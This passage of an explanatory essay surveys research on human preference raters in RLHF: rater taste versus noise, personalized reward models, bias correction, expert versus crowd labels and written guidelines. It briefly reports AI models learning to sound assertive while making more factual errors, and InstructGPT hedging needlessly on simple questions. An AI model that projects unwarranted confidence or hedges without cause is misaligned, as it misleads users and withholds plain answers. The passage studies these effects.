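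Partial pooling reduced the error by 8.6% compared with fitting one line for everyone. It began to outperform the common line at five ratings per person and did worse at around three. Without shrinkage, a personal line needed 20 ratings to match the common line. With preference labels, partial pooling probably needs more than five per person, because a choice contains less information than a score and doesn't reflect the rater's severity.

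### What knowing the rater has added

Raj's correction made no difference to predictions of which response a person would prefer. Accuracy was 68.34% with or without it, because adding an offset to all of one person's scores, or stretching them, doesn't change their order. Most of the improvement in predicting the scores themselves came from the offset, which reduced the error by 7.5% on its own. People's offsets seem fairly stable, since the full method still reduced the error by 7.6% when Raj used each person's earlier ratings to predict their later ones.

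To predict preferences better, a model has to learn taste. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested this by splitting each person's weights into two parts:

weights = shared weights + personal departure

They fitted this model to PRISM and to 200 English-speaking participants in Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. On Community Alignment, it predicted about 67% of new labels, compared with 64% for the reward model they started from. The whole improvement came from the shared weights, since setting every personal departure to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The personal departures didn't improve accuracy even for participants with at least 250 pairs.

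In both datasets, another person's weights predicted a participant's choices about as well as the participant's own weights did. For 60 new participants, using five labels to adjust the shared weights to each person made predictions 1.2 points worse than using the shared weights alone.

The method can detect individual preferences when they are strong. Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial raters with known and often opposite preferences. One set of weights for everyone predicted 52% of their labels, while each rater's own weights predicted 91%. The researchers also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, and accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of labels per person. PRISM therefore has enough labels to reveal a strong preference of that kind, but real preferences may be weaker or take another form.

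Other results look more favourable. Lee and colleagues report better predictions than all the methods they compared, for both familiar and new users, on three benchmarks including PRISM. Their comparison includes a reward model with no personal terms, but the two models also differ in other ways. Eldagla and colleagues' test better isolates the value of knowing the rater, because it removes only the personal terms. They also say, citing private correspondence with LoRe's authors, that a bug in data preparation affected LoRe's published accuracies. When they ran LoRe on corrected data from Community Alignment, it scored about 3 points lower than the original reward model.

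For preference labels, then, the clearest test found no gain from knowing the rater. This doesn't mean that raters have no tastes of their own. A gain in predicting new labels is only a lower bound on taste, because a model can use only the part of taste that its features describe and that it can estimate from the available labels. Suppose the shared component accounts for 40% of the variance in a label, taste for 35% and occasion noise for 25%. A model that knows the shared component perfectly would then predict these labels as follows:

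| Share of the rater's taste it also knows | Accuracy on new labels |
|---|---|
| None | 72% |
| A tenth | 73% |
| Half | 77% |
| All | 83% |

Even if raters' tastes differ a lot, the gain is small when the model captures only a tenth of those differences. Eldagla and colleagues used the internal features of an existing reward model without retraining them. That model had learned to predict one score for everyone, so its features may capture little of what raters disagree about.

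The lower bound also requires test labels from a different session, so that the model gets no credit for predicting a passing mood.

### The case against rater terms

A flexible rater term can fit a person's inconsistency as if it were taste. In Eldagla and colleagues' replication, LoRe predicted 99.5% of the labels it was trained on but only 61% of new ones. People retested in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated 68% of their choices. If the raters in the replication were equally inconsistent, even a perfect model of their stable tastes would predict at most 80% of their labels, so those tastes could not explain the 99.5%.

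To guard against overfitting, researchers usually shrink the personal terms and test them on new labels. They can also swap the terms between raters. If another person's weights predict a rater's labels just as well, the model hasn't learned anything specific to that rater. These checks work, but there may be no useful personal terms left after them.

*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) describes a stricter approach from the Rasch tradition. When a model fits the data poorly, researchers treat this as a sign that something is wrong with the raters, the questions or the concept they are trying to measure, rather than adding terms to improve the fit.

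Another objection is that correcting for the rater assumes the consensus is right. If Cam is the only one who notices when responses cite books that don't exist, the Dawid-Skene model will estimate that Cam makes many errors and give Cam's labels less influence. Correcting for severity has a similar problem, because how severe a rater looks depends on which raters they are compared with. Sachdeva and Boudol found that nine AI models ranked social media comments by hatefulness much as people did, with a correlation of 0.92, but the models had a much higher threshold than people for saying that a comment was dehumanising or called for violence.

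For factual questions, developers can include some items with known answers, which would show that Cam is right. Questions of taste allow no such check, but developers can estimate how raters differ without correcting anyone, and use those estimates to see whose preferences a reward model reflects.

Shrinkage also favours the consensus, because it pulls the estimates for people with few labels closest to the average. Raj's method improved predictions for 72% of participants and worsened them for 28%. Raj warns that if people from underrepresented groups supply fewer ratings, the method will shrink their differences the most, and recommends checking the results for minority raters separately.

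Recording raters' identities also reduces their privacy. A personal term is a profile of what someone likes, and in a dataset about contested values it may reveal their religion or politics. Replacing names with random codes helps, but people's labels and explanations can still identify them, as Chen and colleagues found with their classifier.

Developers can reduce this privacy risk by keeping the identifiers private and publishing only the fitted terms. They can also leave out demographic details, which predict individual ratings poorly. For some purposes, they only need to know that two labels came from the same person, without knowing who that person is.

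### Models of disagreement without identities

A reward model can also predict how much people disagree about a response without representing any individual. It gives each response a mean score m and a variance v:

P(A beats B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(v(A) + v(B)))

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If A's mean is 1 higher, raters prefer A 84% of the time when each response has a variance of 0.5, but only 69% of the time when each variance is 2. The variance includes both differences in taste and noise between occasions.

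Comparisons alone can't determine these variances, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the winning probabilities unchanged. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* solves this by adding two labels for each response that record whether it passes a low standard and whether it passes a high one.

Suppose the low standard is at 0 and the high one at 2. If a response has an 84% chance of passing the low standard, its mean is one standard deviation above 0. If it also has a 50% chance of passing the high one, its mean is 2, so its standard deviation is also 2. Another response might have a 98% chance of passing the low standard and a 50% chance of passing the high one. Its mean is also 2, but its standard deviation is only 1, so people disagree about it less.

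The paper reports better reward models on four datasets with divided opinions, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2. But its extra labels came from other reward models or AI judges, because preference datasets rarely include such labels. The estimated variances may therefore partly reflect how hard it is to predict an AI judge's scores rather than how much people disagree.

### Learning an average reward

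Developers who want one AI model for everyone may still need information about individual raters. As the previous section explained, ordinary reward models rank responses by how often they win comparisons, which can differ from ranking them by average reward. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove what is needed to learn the average reward. They divide people into types, each with its own reward function.

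They choose the average because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. Maximizing the reward of the worst-off type, for example, would require knowing each type's zero point, which comparisons don't reveal. Under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards avoid this problem, and the average is the one that gives everyone equal weight.

Suppose there are two equally common types of rater. Response A's reward is 4 higher than B's for the first type and 1 lower for the second, so its average lead is 1.5. The first type chooses A 98% of the time and the second 27%, or 63% overall. A population whose raters all give A a lead of 0.51 would also choose it 63% of the time, so anonymous labels would be the same in both cases despite the different average leads. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved earlier that comparisons can't determine the ranking by average reward when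 raters are perfectly consistent. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous labels can't determine it even when raters' choices vary, however many labels there are.

Linking two labels from the same person provides some of the missing information. In the population with two types, 52% of people would choose A twice if they judged the pair twice. In the population where everyone agrees, only 39% would. Nobody actually has to repeat a judgment, because Shirali and colleagues train a model on pairs of different comparisons by the same person and use it to predict what would happen if someone repeated one. From this they estimate how much the leads vary between people and correct the usual formula:

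P(A beats B) ≈ σ(average lead) + ½ × σ″(average lead) × variance of the leads

Here σ″ is the second derivative of σ, which is negative when the lead is positive. The correction is approximate. In the example, where the variance of the leads is 6.25, A wins 63% of the time, while the corrected formula gives 52% and the uncorrected formula gives 82%.

If every type labels every pair, a developer can learn the average reward exactly, given enough data, by using only the pairs on which all types agree. This works because each type's odds of choosing A are e raised to the power of its lead. Multiplying the odds adds the leads:

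P(both choose A) / P(both choose B) = e^4 × e^(−1) = e^3

Taking the logarithm and dividing by two, the number of types, gives 1.5, the correct average lead. But the types would agree only about 28% of the time in this example, so most of the labels are discarded. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the AI model directly on the labels, like direct preference optimization, can guarantee the right answer only by discarding every pair on which the types disagree.

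The method was tested on chatbot responses with three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, and one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%. With direct preference optimization, training on unanimous labels raised agreement from 67.4% to 71.7%.

To use all the labels, Shirali and colleagues suggest training a reward model for each type of rater, averaging the models' scores and relabeling the data with the averages. This takes more resources, and it works only if the developer can learn what each type of rater wants. Eldagla and colleagues' results suggest that this may be difficult with current datasets.

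The average also gives more weight to consistent raters. Someone who chooses A 95% of the time counts three times as much as someone who chooses it 73% of the time, whether the first rater cares more about the difference or is just more careful.

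## Whose values remain after training

Hiring more raters averages out individual taste but not a taste that the whole pool shares. If crowdworkers like long answers more than experts do, an average over a thousand crowdworkers will favour long answers just as much as an average over ten. Given enough labels to average out occasion noise, the variance left in the pooled result is:

variance left = pool variance + taste variance / effective number of raters

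Pool variance measures how much results would differ between the rater pools a developer might have hired. In an invented example, pool variance is 0.05 and the variance of one person's own taste is 0.35.

| Effective number of raters | Left from individual taste | Left from the pool | Pool's share of the total left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.05 | 59% |
| 31 | 0.011 | 0.05 | 82% |
| 188 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 96% |

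The pool variance is only a seventh of the individual variance, yet it soon makes up most of what is left.

A variance split within one pool counts this term as part of the response. Suppose that Ana, Ben and Cam, from the first section's table of scores, all like bullet points, and only response 1 has them, so each raises its score by one point. The leftovers stay the same because all three scores rise by the same amount. The variance component for the responses rises from 3 to 4.58, and its share of the total from 63% to 72%. The scores now look more reliable, but the extra variance comes from a taste these three raters share.

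### What labels from one pool leave open

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a similar result for preference labels. They add a term to the Bradley-Terry formula for each rater's bias θ toward some feature, such as length:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + θ × (feature in A − feature in B))

The feature is 1 if a response has it and 0 if not. Suppose a long answer and a short one are equally good, and the biases toward length are 1.5 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 0.5 for Cam. They would choose the long answer 82%, 73% and 62% of the time. But the percentages would be the same if length made an answer one point better and the biases were 0.5, 0 and −0.5.

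The labels therefore determine how the raters' biases differ from one another, as long as the raters' work overlaps on pairs where only one response has the feature. No number of labels can establish the average bias. Someone has to decide how much of the raters' average preference for longer responses counts as quality, which Ferrara and colleagues call a normative decision.

If the developer counts a shared bias of size c as quality, direct preference optimization should in theory multiply the odds of a response with the favored feature by e^(c/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With c = 1 and β = 1, a model that starts out equally likely to give the long or the short answer would end up giving the long one 73% of the time, which matches Ben. With β = 0.5, it would do so 88% of the time, a stronger preference than any of the three raters has.

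Ferrara and colleagues tested this with 60 artificial raters. They signed each response with a first name and gave the raters an average bias of about 1 toward women's names, enough to choose the response with a woman's name 73% of the time if the two responses were otherwise equal. The starting model gave women's names a probability of 50%, and ordinary training raised it to 96%. Adding the bias term to the formula removed 81% to 95% of such shifts, depending on the model and on whether the names signalled gender or race. This version of the method keeps the starting model's rate, so it relies on the starting model being balanced.

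Estimating a separate bias for each rater worked no better than estimating a single bias for the whole pool. The individual estimates were accurate, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.98 with the true values, but the trained model isn't told who gave each label, so it can only learn the average bias. A method that gives more weight to groups of raters whose labels the model fits badly removed only 4% to 18% of the shift. Methods like this address disagreement between raters, which a shared bias doesn't cause.

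The team also used labels from the 227 people who rated MultiPref. These raters chose the longer response about 73% of the time when it had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other. Training on their labels made a small model's answers 33% longer and a larger model's 22% longer. The bias term removed about half of the increase, but no one can tell from the labels whether that is the right amount, since a longer answer is sometimes better.

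The raters favoured Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, as strongly as they favoured length. But training raised the small model's share of formatted answers only from 58% to 62%, a change that could be due to chance, while answer length changed a lot. Labels alone are therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave after training.

### When experts and crowdworkers judge the same pairs

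Appraisal researchers can estimate source effects because bosses and peers rate the same manager. MultiPref allows a similar comparison, since two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of its 10,461 response pairs. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. *Whose Gold?* therefore concentrates on 2,885 pairs where the two experts gave the same label as each other and the two crowdworkers also matched each other. The experts' label differed from the crowdworkers' on 23.6% of these pairs. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie.

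The paper found a similar result on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark whose creators and a group of recruited experts judged some of the same comparisons. On the 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups gave different labels on 30.5% and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

These figures don't prove a pool effect, because two pairs of raters from the same pool would also contradict each other sometimes. Suppose any two raters agree on two-thirds of pairs of responses and nobody calls a tie. Under the agreement model from the section on comparisons, four raters all choose the same response 40% of the time. If we split the four into two pairs at random, each pair is unanimous but the two pairs choose opposite responses 6.7% of the time. Both pairs are therefore unanimous 46.7% of the time, and they contradict each other in 14% of those cases, which is more than the 9.2% in MultiPref.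 Ties make the comparison rough, but differences between individual raters could account for all of the 9.2%.

An analyst could settle this with the existing data by regrouping the four raters into two pairs, each with one expert and one crowdworker, and counting how often the pairs contradict each other. If these mixed pairs contradict each other less often than the experts and crowdworkers do, the difference is a pool effect. *Whose Gold?* doesn't report this check.

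The shifts in win rates are better evidence. Switching from expert to crowd labels changed the win rates of the six AI models in MultiPref by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, so random disagreement alone would produce a standard deviation of only about 1 point. Some of the remaining variation could come from the tastes of a few raters who labeled many comparisons.

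Despite these shifts, the experts' labels and the crowdworkers' labels ranked the six models in the same order. The paper warns against reading too much into this. Two of the models were only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. If ten models were spread evenly over the same range, the estimated chance that at least one would change rank would be 86%, and with twenty models a change would be almost certain.

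The 86% figure is less certain than it looks. The paper supports its method by applying it to six evenly spaced models, where it gives a 28% chance of a change, matching the result from resampling the real data. But the real models were unevenly spaced, and with their actual gaps the method gives roughly 60%, so the match seems to be a coincidence. Adding models within the same range still makes a change more likely, because the models have to be closer together.

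Individual labels matter more for training than for rankings. Suppose experts take away 100 of the wins crowdworkers gave a model for long answers, which the experts find padded, and give it 100 new wins for short ones. The model's win rate doesn't change, but a reward model trained on the experts' labels will score short answers higher than one trained on the crowdworkers' labels. Reversals that follow no pattern would mostly cancel out in a reward model too, so the share of reversed labels doesn't show how different the trained models would be. *Whose Gold?* presents the effect on reward models as a conjecture. Training one reward model on each pool's labels would test it directly.

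The paper tested three AI judges, two of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models. All three agreed with the crowdworkers more often than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 points. How often a company's AI judge agrees with "humans" therefore depends partly on which humans the company hired. The gap could reflect a taste that the judges and the crowdworkers share. It could also arise if the experts were split more often than the crowdworkers, because the paper counts a split as a tie, and a judge that picks a winner can't match a tie.

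In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) had three pools of American raters rate the same 25,500 online comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the third was neither. Five people from each pool rated every comment. On average the pools differed little. The third pool's odds of rating a comment as more toxic were 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not clearly different from the African American pool's. Yet for about 12% of comments, the average rating from the African American or LGBTQ pool differed from the third pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale. These differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the averages across all comments.

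As with MultiPref, some of this is chance, because averages of five ratings vary a good deal. Goyal and colleagues also found that 71% of the comments with large differences between the pools mentioned one of the two identity groups, compared with about half of the comments with no difference. This would be expected if the pools really do judge such comments differently, although comments about identity may just be harder to judge.

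### Raters can agree and be wrong

Raters can agree closely and still label inaccurately, as Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They used instructions hidden from the raters to make AI models answer the same kinds of request in different styles, including a cautious one and an authoritative one. Crowdworkers marked factual errors and were allowed to look things up, and the researchers checked a sample of the answers themselves.

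| Style of the answer | Crowdworkers found a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed most of the errors and ranked the styles in the opposite order to the researchers, reporting the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only 300 answers across five styles, so the differences between their own percentages are uncertain, and they knew what they were looking for. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large for either problem to explain easily.

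In an earlier part of the study, crowdworkers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement. This was the lowest figure for any type of error, but Hosking's team describes it as good. Raters can agree because they all overlook the same mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure how accurately they identified errors.

Assertive answers also received higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. A reward model trained on such scores could learn to reward a confident tone. Hosking and colleagues found tentative evidence of this in Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF. It sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Those models differ from Llama 2 in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

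### What written guidelines change

Developers can reduce disagreement by telling raters what to prefer. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021), Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues had three groups of 20 people label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. One group gave personal opinions, one followed detailed guidelines, and one had only a short definition of hate speech.

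| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The people in the third row were applying the view of whoever wrote the guidelines; they had not come to share a view of what is hateful. In a variance split, individual taste shrinks and the shared component grows, but because of the developer's values. The short definition didn't have this effect, presumably because it left people to decide the difficult cases for themselves.

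Röttger and colleagues think the choice between the two approaches depends on the dataset's purpose. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful should ask for opinions, and a company enforcing a content policy should write guidelines. They object to datasets that attempt neither, because these record neither the range of opinion nor a consistent policy. Another advantage of guidelines is that outsiders can read and criticise them if the developer publishes them, whereas a crowd's shared taste isn't written down.

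Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences as well as their contractors'. They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room, and chose contractors partly for how often they agreed with the researchers. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, many of them from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees, so the questions raters saw depended on customers' interests.

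The instructions also changed between training, when contractors were to put helpfulness to the user first, and the final evaluations, when they were to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If a user asked for something dangerous, a contractor who followed the instructions both times could choose a different response each time.

At least one instruction to the contractors who rated responses seems to have affected the model's behavior. InstructGPT sometimes hedged on simple questions, such as what happens to a pumpkin hit by a fast cannonball. Ouyang's team suspects that this happened because contractors were told to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model learned to score hedged answers higher.

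Guidelines can't settle everything, because principles conflict. If someone has a headache, "take an aspirin" may be more helpful, while "see a doctor" follows the principle of referring people to experts. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in two public datasets of safety preferences, one from Anthropic and one from Peking University. They took 21 principles from a public consultation and had GPT-4o decide which of two responses, if either, each principle favoured.

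The principles conflicted on 15% to 20% of pairs, where a rater has to decide which principle matters more. On most of the others, the principles that applied all favoured the same response, or no principle favoured either. Even when the principles that applied agreed, raters chose the other response in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data and 14% to 20% in the other dataset.

Buyl and colleagues call these departures arbitrary, which seems too strong. Anthropic had let its crowdworkers decide for themselves what was harmful, so they weren't breaking any of these rules. GPT-4o may also have misread some of the pairs. Ordinary inconsistency produces many such cases too, since at the repeat rate in the ChatGPT retest, about a fifth of labels would go against the rater's own preference. The finding that principles conflict in 15% to 20% of pairs is more useful, because better raters or stricter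 enforcement wouldn't remove the need to choose between principles.

### What reaches the trained model

Ouyang and colleagues tested whether InstructGPT's reward model had learned the tastes of particular contractors. They divided the contractors into five groups and tested reward models on each group after training them on the other four. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by contractors who had supplied training data and 69.6% of those made by contractors who had not. The gap of about 3 points suggests that the models learned a little about individuals and much more about what the contractors had in common.

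This is reassuring about individual taste, but it isn't evidence about effects shared by the whole pool, since the fifth group had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions. OpenAI also hired a separate set of raters who had not taken the screening test, and they ranked the AI models much as the original contractors did. That is slightly stronger evidence, but these raters came from the same two vendors.

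A direct test would train otherwise identical models on feedback from different people. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate AI responses about gender, then trained seven AI models separately on the ratings of different groups. Each group in a comparison contributed the same number of ratings.

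| Groups compared | Measure | Difference between the trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal and conservative raters | Emotional awareness | 5.0 points better with liberal raters |
| White and Black raters | Emotional awareness | 4.7 points better with White raters |
| Female and male raters | Toxicity | 3.4 points better with female raters |

The choice of raters can change how a model behaves, though only modestly on these measures. Models trained on two random halves of the raters would also differ somewhat, and the 3 to 5 points should be compared with that difference. Raters within each group also disagreed a lot, with reliability on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement.

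The developer's technical choices also affected the results. Training on every individual rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than training on majority votes, and a five-point scale reduced it by 22% more than a yes/no format. These are relative changes, so we can't compare them directly with the percentage-point differences between groups. Ali and colleagues conclude that the technical choices had the stronger effect. If so, two developers could hire the same raters and still get noticeably different models.

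A language model may also fail to adopt the raters' priorities even when its reward model largely reflects them. Buyl's team inferred how human raters ranked the 21 principles when they conflicted, then measured the share of pairs of principles that each model ranked in the opposite order. A random ranking would reverse about 50%. On Anthropic's data, two reward models trained on the human labels reversed only 14% and 21%, but the language models trained with those reward models reversed 71% and 44%. Before that training, the language models reversed 69% and 39%, so the training did not bring them closer to the raters' ranking.

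That result comes from asking the language models which of two responses was better. It shows that even when a reward model fits its raters, an AI model trained with it won't necessarily apply the raters' priorities when judging responses. RLHF may still have changed what the models write, since a model can write in a way that fits those priorities and still judge other people's responses differently.

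### Whose opinions models express

Another approach is to compare a finished model's answers with opinion surveys, as *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) did for seven open reward models from 2023. Elle had each model score every possible answer to each question in a set of American surveys, converted the scores into percentages, and measured how close these were to the answers of 60 demographic groups.

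How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, but the models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The order was most consistent for income (0.91) and political party (0.83), and hardly consistent for US citizenship (0.05). The models most closely matched people in the American South who had less formal education, which is surprising if one expects reward models to reflect the views of the educated professionals who build them.

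The method may explain part of this. If a reward model gives four answers nearly equal scores, the converted percentages are all close to 25%, which matches an evenly divided group better than one in which 80% choose the same answer. Any reward model with nearly equal scores would then seem to match divided groups better than those with firm views. Elle did find poor matches for people with more extreme politics and for some religious groups. A common order could therefore come from how the groups' answers are spread, even if the models have not learned anyone's opinions.

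More recent work suggests that the answer depends on which dataset is used to profile a model. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026) compared AI models with human annotators in content moderation. When the models' profiles came from three datasets other than the annotators' own, the models were consistently closest to women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania and furthest from men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa. When the profiles came from the annotators' dataset, the closest groups varied from model to model.

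*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) used the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, and found that asking questions in the language of a country's questionnaire moved a model's answers toward that country's opinions. A model that answers differently in Arabic and English doesn't have one set of opinions that we could trace to one pool of raters.

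Training that follows a model's initial training on text also changes how it portrays other people's opinions. *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026) had models simulate survey answers from different groups. Models with only the initial training shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while models with further training roughly doubled them. A model with further training might therefore make liberals and conservatives, or old and young people, seem further apart than they are. If developers used such a model to simulate raters instead of using real ones, the simulated pool would exaggerate the pool effects.

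These surveys of finished models cannot isolate the raters' contribution, because a model's opinions also come from its initial training text, the example answers written for it and the developer's guidelines. The lean toward secular values in the 21 models described earlier could have come from any of these sources. The few experiments like Ali's, in which only the raters change, are much better evidence.

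### How much training still uses human labels

This matters less if developers no longer use human preference labels, and no published data seem to show how much they still use them. Buyl and colleagues describe AI annotators as an increasingly popular and cheaper source of preferences, but Ghafouri and colleagues, writing in 2026, still consider human preferences central to safety training. A developer may use people for some kinds of prompt and AI models for the rest, so the two accounts are compatible.

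When a single AI model replaces the raters, its preferences affect every label. Written principles limit this, but they leave gaps here too. In the version of Anthropic's method that Buyl and colleagues describe, an AI model compares two responses using one principle at a time from a list. When two principles conflict, the label depends on which one happened to be used.

AI annotators may also have different priorities from people. In Buyl's analysis of Anthropic's data, human raters gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty. Three commercial models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) mostly gave the most weight to supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views. The three models resembled each other more than they resembled the raters, so a developer who used all three as annotators would still get a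 fairly uniform pool.

Human labels can have an indirect influence even where AI models do the labelling, because earlier human labels may have shaped those models. *Whose Gold?* suggests this may be why its three AI judges sided with the crowdworkers, since developers usually collect preference data from paid crowds instead of screened experts. The idea is untested, because testing it would require knowing which preference data was used to train each judge.
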